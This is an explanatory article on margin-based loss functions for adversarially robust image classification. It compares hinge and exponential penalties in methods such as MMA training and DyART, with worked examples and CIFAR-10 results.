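# Margin-based loss functions for adversarial training and the role of smoothness

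## What is a margin, and what does adversarial training do to it?

Margin-based loss functions train classifiers to keep their predictions when someone tampers slightly with the input. The margin of an example is the distance the input must move before the predicted class changes. A margin-based loss penalises a network only for examples whose margin falls short of a chosen target. These losses grew out of adversarial training, a common defence in which a network trains on inputs that an attack has already altered. Most of the work concerns images and is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

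A classifier of this kind gives every class a raw score, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $y$ for the correct class. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, once exponentials have turned the logits into probabilities. What one really wants to minimise is the error rate, but the error rate is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a prediction flips, so gradients are useless on it. Cross-entropy takes its place and is therefore a surrogate loss.

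Networks that score well on ordinary inputs still fail on inputs that an attacker picks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid input that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified original but that the network puts in another class. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an eight-bit image. Budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

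### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L a loss such as cross-entropy. The attack solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. Training solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

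Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the inner problem. It starts from the original input, or from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. It then repeats the process from the new point. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount. After a fixed number of steps (ten is typical in training), the perturbed input replaces the original, and the optimiser updates the weights as in ordinary training.

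An exact solution would guarantee robustness, since a near-zero loss at the worst allowed perturbation means that no allowed perturbation fools the model. PGD does not guarantee this, because the loss is not a concave function of the input and the search may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that this is less of a problem than it seems. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. Croce and Hein later showed that the conjecture needs care in practice, because PGD with a fixed step size or with cross-entropy loss can miss adversarial examples.

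AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD; FAB, which searches for the nearest boundary point; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four fail. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard covering more than 120 defences, scores its entries with AutoAttack.

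### Logit margin and margin

The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature, and it pays to separate them early. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit,

$$\phi(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k\ne y} z_k(x).$$

It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, and it lives in the network's output. The margin lives in the input space. For a correctly classified example it is the distance, in a stated norm, to the decision boundary, which is the set of points where the logit margin equals zero:

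$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x+\delta) = 0.$$

A linear classifier with two input features shows the difference. Suppose there are two classes and the logit margin of the true class is $w\cdot x + b$, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. At the point $x = (3, 2)$, the logit margin is $9 + 8 - 5 = 12$.

The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path to it runs in the direction $-w$ and ends at (1.56, 0.08). The length of this path is the ℓ2 margin, which equals the logit margin of 12 divided by the ℓ2 length of $w$, so $12/5 = 2.4$. In the ℓ∞ norm, lowering both coordinates by $t$ is a perturbation of size $t$, the same as lowering only one. Each unit of $t$ reduces the logit margin by $3 + 4 = 7$, so the ℓ∞ margin is $12/7$, about 1.71, and the path ends at (9/7, 2/7).

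Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles the logit margin to 24. The line does not move, because $6x_1 + 8x_2 = 10$ describes the same points as before, so both distances are unchanged. Scaling up a network's outputs can therefore make its logit margins arbitrarily large without making it more robust.

In the linear case, the logit margin ranks examples correctly by their distance to the boundary, since that distance is the logit margin divided by the same constant for every example. This ranking can fail in a deep network. The logits change steeply in some regions of the input space and slowly in others, so an example with a large logit margin may be closer to the boundary than one with a small logit margin. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to earlier defences that used the logit margin to decide which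 training examples were most vulnerable.

The scale of the logits can also weaken an attack. When the network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and may round to exactly zero in finite-precision arithmetic. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence and divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000, which changes no prediction and hence no margin. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little success. After the division, the same attack found many more adversarial examples, so the apparent robustness had come largely from the size of the logits.

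### Robust accuracy describes the distribution of margins

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may move each one by up to ε. Against a perfect attacker, this is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly to begin with and whose margin exceeds ε.

A curve of robust accuracy against the attack budget ε describes the whole distribution of margins. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is zero, and its drop between two budgets is the share of examples whose margins lie between them. If misclassified examples are given a margin of zero, the area under the entire curve is the average margin. An attack that misses an adversarial example makes the margin look larger than it is, so measured curves are upper estimates.

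In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained several networks on CIFAR-10. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training enlarges each example's margin until it reaches a target. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 budgets, under repeated PGD attacks on that network combined with perturbations transferred from the others.

| Training method | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
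|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ε = 1.0 | 83.25 | 66.69 | 46.08 | 26.05 | 11.92 | 4.21 |
| PGD training, ε = 2.5 | 65.17 | 55.60 | 45.76 | 35.76 | 26.00 | 17.27 |
| MMA training, target 3.0 | 82.11 | 64.22 | 46.41 | 30.23 | 17.85 | 8.73 |

The lower two curves cross between budgets 1.0 and 1.5, so which network is more robust depends on the budget. The area under each curve, up to a budget of 2.5, is about 1.02 by the trapezoid rule. The two networks therefore have nearly the same amount of margin in that range, but it is distributed very differently across the examples. The PGD network misclassifies more than a third of the images even without perturbation, but at the largest budget it is robust on twice as many images as the other network.

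### What a fixed budget does to an individual margin

Adversarial training applies one ε to every example, although some photographs are far more ambiguous than others. Ding and colleagues found that the effect of this training on an example's margin depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the example's current margin.

Suppose that the worst perturbation within the budget brings an example's logit margin down to some value m, and that a training step then improves this worst value. Before the step, some point within distance ε had a logit margin as low as m. After the step, none has. The step has therefore pushed outwards the contour on which the logit margin equals m, as seen from the example. What that does for the margin depends on where the contour lies:

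- If ε equals the margin, the worst perturbation just reaches the decision boundary, m is zero, and the contour is the boundary itself. The margin grows.
- If ε is below the margin, the attack fails and m is positive. The contour lies between the example and the boundary, so its distance is a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that lower bound.
- If ε is above the margin, the attack succeeds and m is negative. The contour lies on the far side of the boundary. Training raises an upper bound on the margin, and the margin underneath is free to shrink.

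A one-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the last possibility. Suppose an attacker can move an input in only one direction, by a distance δ, and the logit margin after the move is $1 - \delta$. The prediction flips at δ = 1, so the margin is 1. With training at ε = 2, the worst logit margin is −1. Suppose a training step changes the logit margin to $0.2 - 0.4\delta$. The worst logit margin within ε rises to −0.6, which lowers the adversarial loss, and the contour at −1 moves from distance 2 to distance 3. But the prediction now flips at δ = 0.5, so the step has halved the margin.

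Raising a lower bound on the margin also does not guarantee that the margin itself grows. With ε = 0.5, a step to $2.1 - 3\delta$ improves the worst value from 0.5 to 0.6 but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.7. The theorem does guarantee that a margin already above ε stays above it, which is all that adversarial training requires for such an example. It gives no corresponding guarantee for an example whose margin does not already exceed ε.

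The theorem assumes that the step lowers the worst loss on the example being considered, and it applies only to training on the logit margin. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues derive only an approximate version of the lower-bound result, which covers perturbation budgets no larger than a slightly conservative estimate of the margin.

Margins are close to zero early in training, so the analysis predicts that a large fixed budget, which exceeds nearly all of them, should work badly and that a budget that starts small and grows should work better. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, ordinary PGD training collapsed, and the network reached only 10.90% accuracy on unaltered images, barely above chance for ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead raised the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy was 58.36% without an attack and 41.13%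 under attack at 8/255. These results support the theorem but don't prove the mechanism, because they would also fit the more general idea that networks learn a hard task better after an easy start.

Ding and colleagues also picked 500 CIFAR-10 training images at random and estimated each one's ℓ2 margin after every epoch, using a 1,000-step attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They did this for two networks, one trained with PGD at ε = 2.5 and one with MMA at a target of 3.0. Both networks began with nearly all margins close to zero, and the average margin rose in both. In the PGD network, however, a group of images kept margins near zero throughout, while the margins of others went past 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins under 0.05 with PGD training, compared with 20.4% with MMA training. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training enlarges the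 margins of easy examples and "gives up" on hard ones.

Much of that gap is probably a difference in ordinary accuracy. Their definition gives a misclassified image a margin of zero, and the table above implies that the same two networks misclassify 34.8% and 17.9% of test images. That difference of 17 percentage points is almost the same as the one in the histograms, though the match is only suggestive because the histograms show training images. Small positive margins are more common in the MMA network, where 17.9% of test images have a positive margin of at most 0.5, compared with 9.6% in the PGD network. Giving up on hard examples therefore seems to mean mostly leaving them misclassified.

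PGD training produced a slightly larger average margin than MMA training, but smaller margins on the more vulnerable images. When a different minimum-distance attack was run on the first 1,000 test images, the mean distance was 1.19 for the PGD network and 1.09 for the MMA network. The median was 0.88 for PGD and 0.92 for MMA, and the 25th percentile was 0.00 for PGD and 0.21 for MMA. Training with a fixed budget had added more margin to images that were already safe.

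The choice of comparison also favours the margin method. A budget of 2.5 was the largest that Ding and colleagues tried in this setting, and their theory predicts the most trouble there. PGD training at ε = 1.0 reaches 83.25% accuracy without an attack and stays close to the MMA network for attack budgets up to 1.0. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen ε achieves a similar trade-off. The practical objection to a fixed budget is then that someone has to find the right one, and that it will be a compromise between examples that could tolerate a larger budget and examples that need a smaller one.

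### Which way the boundary moves

The theorem applies to one example at a time, but a real training step lowers the average loss over a batch. Because the model uses the same weights for every example, a change that moves the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. Xu and colleagues set out to measure how often this happens.

If we treat training as continuous in time, we can define the boundary's speed relative to an example as the rate at which that example's margin changes. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the example, making it safer. The sign depends on whether the training update raises or lowers the logit margin at the boundary point closest to the example. If the update raises it, the model now classifies that point correctly, and the boundary has moved away.

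The experiment used a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, in two states of partial training on CIFAR-10. The first network had been trained ordinarily to 85% accuracy and had 0% robust accuracy, while the second had been adversarially trained to 75% accuracy, and 42% under a 20-step PGD attack. They ran a single step of adversarial training on each network, using one batch, ten-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and computed the margin and the boundary's speed for each correctly classified image. The boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of the vulnerable images (those with margins below 8/255) in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was computed on the batch containing those images.

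The percentages are based only on the direction in which each image's boundary was moving. Xu and colleagues calculated the speed as a derivative, without comparing margins before and after the step, and rescaled the speeds for plotting, so the results don't show how much margin the affected images lost. To keep the estimates accurate, they also discarded images for which the FAB attack had not found a convincing nearest boundary point. Both headline figures come from one batch, but a longer run supports them. It applied the same measurement throughout adversarial training, except for the first ten epochs, and the share of vulnerable images with an approaching boundary fell over time but never reached zero.

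Some conflict between examples is likely when they share one set of weights. The fixed-budget loss contains no term for distance, so when two images need conflicting updates, nothing in the loss favors the one nearer the boundary. A loss on the margin itself can do so by penalizing only examples short of the target margin, and the penalty can grow steeper as the distance shrinks. It also removes the need to pick one attack radius for every image, since each has its own distance to the boundary. But training must then find that distance, and work out how it changes with the weights, for a network whose boundary has no formula.

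## How do hinge and exponential penalties differ?

A margin-based loss needs a penalty function that turns each example's distance from the boundary into a number to minimise. Suppose for now that the exact margin of every correctly classified training example is available. Write R for that margin and γ for the target margin. The simplest penalty is the shortfall,

$$h(R) = \max\{0,\; \gamma - R\}.$$

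The hinge penalty decreases linearly to zero as an example's distance from the boundary reaches a target γ, and stays at zero beyond it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues used it to train deep networks for large margins in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*. They reasoned that a correctly classified example only needs to lie γ away from the boundary, so its penalty should be proportional to how far it falls short. Ding and colleagues used the same penalty in the MMA training objective.

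Xu and colleagues chose a curved penalty for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), their remedy for the conflict between examples. Their truncated exponential penalty is

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < \gamma, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where α is a positive constant that controls how sharply the curve bends. DyART multiplies the penalty by a constant λ and adds it to the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images. Both penalties vanish beyond the target, so the difference between them concerns only the examples that still fall short.

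### The slope is what counts

Gradient descent never uses the value of a penalty, only its slope. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's parameters θ is $h'(R)\,\nabla_\theta R$, so a descent step moves the parameters along

$$-h'(R)\,\nabla_\theta R.$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta R$ is the direction in which this example's margin grows fastest, and the number $-h'(R)$ in front of it is the example's weight in the update. Below the target, the hinge has slope −1, so every example there has a weight of 1. The exponential has slope $-e^{-\alpha R}$ there, so the weight is 1 at the boundary and declines with distance from it.

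With a hinge penalty and a target of 16/255, an image with a margin of 2/255 and one with a margin of 14/255 have equal weight in the update, even though the first image's penalty is seven times as large (14/255 versus 2/255). The exponential penalty with α = 3 gives the first, more vulnerable image slightly more weight, although the two penalties are nearly the same, at about 0.33 and 0.28.

With more than two classes, how the hinge terms are combined also matters. Elsayed and colleagues compute a separate distance to the boundary with each rival class, then take either the maximum or the sum of the resulting penalties. With the maximum, only the nearest boundary counts, and the example's weight is 1. With the sum, an image within γ of three boundaries contributes three terms of weight 1, so images near several boundaries can have more influence on the update, although each term's slope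 is still −1.

MMA training departs further from the formula. Ding and colleagues state their objective with the hinge, but for an image whose margin is below the target, they minimise the cross-entropy at its closest boundary point, which they locate with a smoothed version of the logit margin. The network assigns the true class a probability of one half at that point, so the loss there is log 2, about 0.69, however far the point is from the image.

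The gradient varies from image to image. Two of their propositions together imply that, in the ℓ2 norm, an image's weight is half the steepness of the smoothed logit margin at the boundary point, provided the network and the norm are smooth enough for the margin to have a gradient. For the linear classifier in the previous section, with $w = (3, 4)$, the steepness is 5 and the weight is 2.5. Doubling all the logits doubles the weight to 5 without changing any distance. MMA training therefore keeps the hinge's cut-off but not its equal weights, so its results are not a clean test of a penalty with slope −1.

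### When examples compete

Xu and colleagues ask for a penalty that is decreasing and convex. A decreasing penalty encourages larger margins, and a convex one can flatten as the margin grows, which gives the smallest margins the largest weights. The hinge meets both conditions, but it is a straight line below the target, so it gives all margins there the same weight. Prioritising the smallest margins requires a strictly convex curve.

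A penalty that decreases as $R$ grows does not necessarily give the most weight to images near the boundary. For example, $(\gamma^2 - R^2)/2$ falls to zero at the target $R = \gamma$, but its slope is $-R$, so an image on the boundary would have no weight and images that had almost reached the target would dominate the update.

The argument is easiest to follow with two training images. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of their margins with respect to the parameters, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights. If training takes infinitely small steps on the margin penalty alone, the margin of image 1 changes at the rate

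$$\frac{dR_1}{dt} = w_1 \|g_1\|^2 + w_2\, (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

The term with $w_1$ is the image's own contribution and is never negative. The term with $w_2$ is the side effect of enlarging the other margin. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative and the images compete. Image 1 then gains margin only if

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} > \frac{-\,g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}.$$

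A strictly convex penalty raises the left-hand side whenever image 1 has the smaller margin, so more conflicts between a vulnerable image and a safer one are resolved in favour of the vulnerable image.

However, the right-hand side depends on the network, not on the penalty. If the safer image has a much longer gradient, because a small change in the parameters shifts its boundary a long way, its $R_i$ can still increase at the other image's expense, even with a smaller weight. The penalty guarantees only that $R_1$ and $R_2$ do not both decrease at once, because the weighted sum $w_1\,dR_1/dt + w_2\,dR_2/dt$ equals the squared length of the combined update and so cannot be negative.

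A real batch also holds many images, and the update for each one affects the others. The cross-entropy term adds an update that does not take margins into account, and real steps have a finite length. The loss is convex in R, but as a function of the parameters it is as irregular as for any deep network. So a steeper slope makes an image more likely to gain margin, but some images with steep slopes will still lose it.

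### How much does the exponential bend?

We can give made-up gradients to the two images with margins of 2/255 and 14/255. The vulnerable image's gradient has length 1, the safer image's has length 2, and their dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is −1.2. The vulnerable image then gains margin only if its weight is more than 1.2 times the other's. The table shows the weights under four penalties and how fast each margin would change, in arbitrary units.

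| Penalty | Weight at 2/255 | Weight at 14/255 | Ratio of weights | Change in smaller margin | Change in larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | +2.80 |
| Exponential, α = 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | −0.04 | +2.22 |
| Exponential, α = 8 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.46 | +0.17 | +1.45 |
| Exponential, α = 50 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 10.5 | +0.60 | −0.55 |

Under the hinge, the vulnerable image loses margin while the safe one gains a lot. At α = 3, the vulnerable image still loses margin, but less. At α = 8, both images gain margin, and at α = 50, the vulnerable image gains margin while the safe one loses it.

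The published setting for DyART on CIFAR-10 is α = 3, which makes the exponential almost a hinge. The weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance of 1/α, which here is a third of the full pixel range, or 85/255. That is more than five times the target of 16/255, so training uses only the first, nearly straight part of the curve. An image on the boundary has just 1.21 times the weight of an image about to reach the target. α would have to be nearly 15 to give the 2/255 image twice the weight of the 14/255 image.

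All of this depends on the unit of distance. The published settings express the target as 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which implies pixel values between 0 and 1. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) used the same α, target and λ to retrain DyART on a smaller network. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead, the target would be 16, and an α of 3 would make the ratio between the two weights $e^{36}$, which is more than $10^{15}$. Images near the target would then have almost no influence on training.

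The size of λ is also consistent with the smaller scale. DyART uses λ = 1000, so for an image near the boundary, increasing the distance to the boundary by one pixel step (1/255) lowers the loss by just under 4. For comparison, a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The margin term is already strong on this scale, and its effect per pixel step would be 255 times larger if the distances ran to 255.

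An α tuned for one norm doesn't carry over to another. In the ℓ2 measurements described earlier, the MMA network had a 25th-percentile margin of 0.21 and a median of 0.92. At α = 3, an image at the 25th percentile would have more than eight times the weight of an image at the median, if both fell short of the target. The penalty would therefore be sharply curved in the ℓ2 norm, although the same α leaves it almost linear in the ℓ∞ norm.

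### What changing α does to accuracy

The hinge is also the limiting case of the exponential. The formula divides by α and has no value at α = 0, but its slope, $-e^{-\alpha R}$, is then −1 everywhere below the target. The penalties themselves agree too, once a constant is subtracted:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to 0} \frac{e^{-\alpha R} - e^{-\alpha\gamma}}{\alpha} = \gamma - R.$$

The subtracted term does not depend on R, so it does not affect any gradient. Training with α = 0 is therefore the same as training with the hinge, and it directly tests whether the exponential's curvature helps.

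Xu and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers. They kept the target at 16/255 and λ at 1000, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| α | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hinge slope) | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
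| 8 | 86.36 | 53.93 | 20.08 |

The hinge has the best robust accuracy at both budgets. The difference between α = 0 and α = 3 at 8/255 is nine images out of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set, far too few to rank the penalties. Raising α to 8 increases ordinary accuracy by 1.26 percentage points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.85 points at 8/255 and 1.47 at 16/255. Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce gaps of this size, so the consistent direction across the three rows is more informative than any single difference.

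As α increases from 0 to 8, the share of misclassified images falls from 14.9% to 13.6%, while the share with a positive margin of at most 8/255 rises from 30.3% to 32.4%. The share with margins above 16/255 falls from 21.6% to 20.1%. The average margin, with each margin capped at 16/255, stays close to 8.6/255 in all three networks, as estimated by the trapezoid rule. In these runs, a larger α improves accuracy on unperturbed images but reduces robustness, and the reduction is larger at a budget of 16/255 than at 8/255.

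This result only partly matches the convexity argument. A penalty that favours vulnerable images should give up some large margins, and it does. It should also raise small margins, but the evidence for this is weaker, because fewer images clear 8/255 than with the hinge. The only gain is at a budget of zero, where the network classifies more images correctly, though with little margin. Perhaps the extra weight near the boundary keeps some images from crossing it during training.

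The hinge's advantage may come from the weight of the margin term rather than the shape of the penalty. Raising α lowers the weight of every image that is not exactly on the boundary, so with λ held at 1000 it weakens the margin term relative to cross-entropy. If margins were spread evenly between zero and the target, the average weight would be 1 for the hinge, 0.91 at α = 3 and 0.79 at α = 8. A weaker margin term should by itself make the network more accurate and less robust, whatever the penalty's shape. An experiment could separate the two effects by raising λ to about 1,270 at α = 8, to offset the lower average weight, and checking whether the hinge still does better.

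The comparison by Brooks and colleagues has a similar problem. They replaced a hinge with DyART's exponential, and robustness improved only when they also raised λ from 25 to 1,000. The evidence so far suggests that α mildly affects the balance between accuracy and robustness, which λ also controls.

### Does the boundary move the right way?

The case for the exponential penalty rests on a claim about how the decision boundary moves, and accuracy is only indirect evidence for that claim. Xu and colleagues also tested it directly by measuring the boundary's speed relative to individual images under DyART and under adversarial training. Among the images with the smallest margins, the boundary was moving closer to 29.2% under adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART.

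This is good evidence that DyART as a whole reduces the conflict it was designed to reduce. About one vulnerable image in seven still has an approaching boundary, as expected if the weights make this less likely but don't rule it out. But the test compares two complete training methods, which differ in much more than the curvature of a penalty. DyART acts on the closest boundary point at any distance, while adversarial training uses a point an attack finds within a fixed budget. DyART also applies cross-entropy to unaltered images and leaves misclassified images out of the margin term.

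The missing control is DyART with α = 0, the hinge version. If it also brought the share down to around 15%, the shape of the penalty would have contributed nothing. At α = 3 the shape probably contributes little, since a weight advantage of at most 1.21 can decide only conflicts that were already nearly balanced. The cut-off separates images much more sharply than the curve does, because at α = 3 an image just below the target still has a weight of 0.83, while an image just above it has none.

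## Why does the penalty stop at a target, and where should the target be?

An image stops contributing to the margin update once its margin passes the target, and contributes again if later updates pull the margin back below it. The target is meant to reserve the network's limited capacity for images that still need margin. Xu and colleagues give a narrower reason for DyART's threshold, which is to avoid training on boundary points too far from the original images.

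A cut-off can turn an image's loss of margin into a gain without any curvature in the penalty, as the two competing images from the previous section show. Under the hinge, the vulnerable image lost margin at a rate of 0.20 while the safer one gained at 2.80. Once the safer image crosses the target, its weight drops to zero. The vulnerable image then gains margin at a rate of 1.00, and the safer image loses it at 1.20 because their gradients conflict. The safer image soon falls below the target, regains its weight and rises again. If the steps are very small, it stays close to the target and spends 30% of the time below it, which is just enough to cancel its losses (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). The vulnerable image therefore gains margin at an average rate of 0.64.

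Neither method drops an image from training. DyART still applies cross-entropy to the unaltered image. For a correctly classified image whose margin is below the target, MMA training weights the cross-entropy on the unaltered image by one third and the loss at the closest boundary point by two thirds. Above the target, only the one-third term remains.

The cut-off also applies to relatively few images. The DyART network with the hinge slope and a target of 16/255 correctly classifies 21.55% of test images under attacks of that size. If training images had similar margins, the cut-off would exempt about a fifth of them from the penalty by the end of training. The true share is probably higher, since networks usually have larger margins on their training images.

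### Losses that never reach zero

Cross-entropy has no cut-off. With two classes, it equals $\ln(1+e^{-\phi})$, where $\phi$ is the logit margin. This keeps falling as $\phi$ grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss further, which has a useful effect for linear classifiers.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved the main result, and Wu and Yu restate it for two classes in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, and the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as cross-entropy is. Then, even though the loss has no explicit distance term, gradient descent with a small constant step converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier for almost all such datasets. This is the classifier whose smallest margin on the training set is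 as large as possible.

For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the logit margin is $\|w\|R$, so the loss on a confidently classified example is approximately $e^{-\|w\|R}$. Apart from a constant factor, this is an exponential penalty with α equal to $\|w\|$. On separable data $\|w\|$ grows without limit, so α does too. An example with $R = 0.5$ has 2.7 times the weight of one with $R = 0.6$ when $\|w\| = 10$, and about 22,000 times the weight when $\|w\| = 100$. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence the direction of $w$.

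A large minimum margin doesn't imply that most margins are large. Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier with logistic regression (two-class cross-entropy) to separate handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST. The minimum margin rose towards its maximum, as the theorem predicts, but the average margin fell sharply within a few epochs and then kept falling as most images moved closer to the boundary.

If the weights start at zero and the classifier has no constant term, the first full gradient step points in exactly the direction that maximises the average signed margin, which counts misclassified examples as negative. Any later change of direction can only lower that average, which explains part of the decline. Wu and Yu note that the two quantities need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset. They found the same pattern in small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they had to estimate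 the distances from gradients sampled around each image.

Wu and Yu then trained networks with a term that rewards the average margin, measured in the network's last hidden layer. The reward stops at a ceiling so that a few examples with huge margins can't dominate the average. A second term limits how much the network stretches distances from one layer to the next. On CIFAR-10, a network with one hidden layer had an average margin of 0.17 after ordinary training, 0.45 with the stretching term alone and 0.54 with both terms. Most of the gain came from limiting the stretching. They report no run without the ceiling, so the experiment does not show how much the ceiling helped.

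### Slow margins and growing logits

Convergence to the maximum margin can also be extremely slow. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, give an example with a single training point, (1, 0), and a classifier whose initial weights are (0, c). The largest possible margin is 1. Each gradient step increases only the first weight, which after $t$ steps is roughly $\ln t$, while the second weight stays at c and keeps the boundary tilted. The margin is

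$$\frac{\ln t}{\sqrt{(\ln t)^2 + c^2}}.$$

With c = 10, reaching a margin of 0.5 takes a little over 300 steps, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly a billion. The lower bound that Charles and colleagues give for this example is too high. For c = 1 and a margin of 0.5, it implies at least eight steps, but direct calculation gives two. The number of steps does grow exponentially with c, so their qualitative conclusion still holds.

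The linear classifier in the first section had a logit margin of 12 at the point (3, 2), which gives a cross-entropy of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the weights lowers this to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ without moving the boundary. Liu and Chan (2022) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* that the same thing happens in deep networks. Once a network classifies an image correctly, training can drive the loss and its gradient towards zero by increasing the weights, even if the image remains close to the boundary.

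To test this, they varied weight decay, which penalises large weights and so limits the growth of the logits. They measured an "effective margin", the logit margin divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the input. This equals the ℓ2 margin if the network is linear all the way to the decision boundary, and otherwise approximates it. The results below are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacked with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

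| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Mean effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 82.10 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 55.77 | 4.19 | 0.41 |

Margins are larger with stronger weight decay, which supports the argument. But the network still has almost no robustness to attacks, and at the strongest setting it misclassifies 44% of images without an attack. The averages also include only correctly classified images, so the last row may partly reflect which images the weaker network still classifies correctly. Growing logits explain some, but far from all, of the missing margin in ordinary training.

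A cut-off alone would not prevent this shortcut. A hinge that stopped once the logit margin reached 20 would still penalise the linear classifier at (3, 2), but doubling the weights would raise its logit margin to 24 and remove the penalty. A target set as a distance in input space doesn't have this problem.

### Reaching a chosen margin

Adversarial training brings distance into the loss through the perturbation budget. For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε lowers the logit margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Charles and colleagues first analyse the perceptron loss, $\max\{0, -\phi\}$, which is zero for every correctly classified example. Its adversarial version is

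$$\max\{0,\; \varepsilon\|w\| - \phi\} = \|w\|\,\max\{0,\; \varepsilon - R\},$$

where $R$ counts as negative for a misclassified example. Apart from the factor $\|w\|$, this is the hinge penalty on the margin, with the attack budget as its target.

They prove that this training stops. Let ρ be the largest minimum margin that any linear classifier through the origin achieves on the data, and assume that no input is longer than 1. Starting from zero weights and processing one example at a time, training makes at most

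$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\rho-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates that change the weights. After that, every training example has a margin of at least ε. The proof compares two rates. Each update moves the weights by at least ρ − ε in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, while the length of the weight vector grows no faster than $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the square root of the number of updates. The progress in one direction cannot exceed the total length, so the updates must end.

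The bound on the number of updates rises sharply as the target approaches ρ. If ρ is 0.5, training needs at most 25 updates for a target of 0.25, 841 for 0.45, and 22,201 for 0.49. These are worst cases, and training may finish much sooner. If the target exceeds ρ, no linear classifier meets it for every example, so the updates never stop.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent on adversarial examples reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in $1/(\rho-\varepsilon)$, whereas ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many. Adversarial examples alone don't guarantee this speed-up. If the training method can choose any classifier that separates all the original and adversarial examples so far, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of the data.

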